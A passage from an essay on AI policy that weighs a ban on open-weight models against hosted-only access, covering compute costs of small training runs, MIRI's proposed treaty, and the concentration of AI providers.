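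*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, takes a more relaxed view. It is neutral on open weights and doubts that they will last, but favors waiting over spending political effort on a ban. If companies learn to make their hosted models safe, a lead of about six months over open ones would give the hosted models time to warn people about dangerous open models and help them prepare. That might be long enough to repair software, but it would not be long enough to develop and distribute a vaccine. The argument also assumes that the leading models are trustworthy, and according to the essay, nobody yet knows how to ensure that.

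### The cost of having no open tier

A rule with no open tier would have to stop people from publishing even small models, which are easy to make. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, can complete a 10^22 FLOP training run in about a week. Their proposed treaty, MIRI's plan to prevent superintelligence, leaves clusters of that size unmonitored, partly because smaller clusters are harder for authorities to find. A total ban on open weights would need much more intrusive enforcement than the treaty, reaching university laboratories and perhaps hobbyists.

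Putting narrow models behind controlled access would also send more customers to a few companies. According to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), three providers account for about 88% of the AI that American businesses use through programming interfaces. Its author works for Reflection, which develops open models, and the figure leaves out businesses that run models themselves. Those businesses would have to use a hosting company, so a clinic that now transcribes recordings on its own computer would have to send them to someone else.

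Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would sacrifice useful AI, hurt financial markets, end the American lead in AI, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian governments. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify all this. If their estimate of the danger is right, it is a strong argument for closing models that could lead to superintelligence, but not for closing a model that can only transcribe speech, which their treaty would not require.
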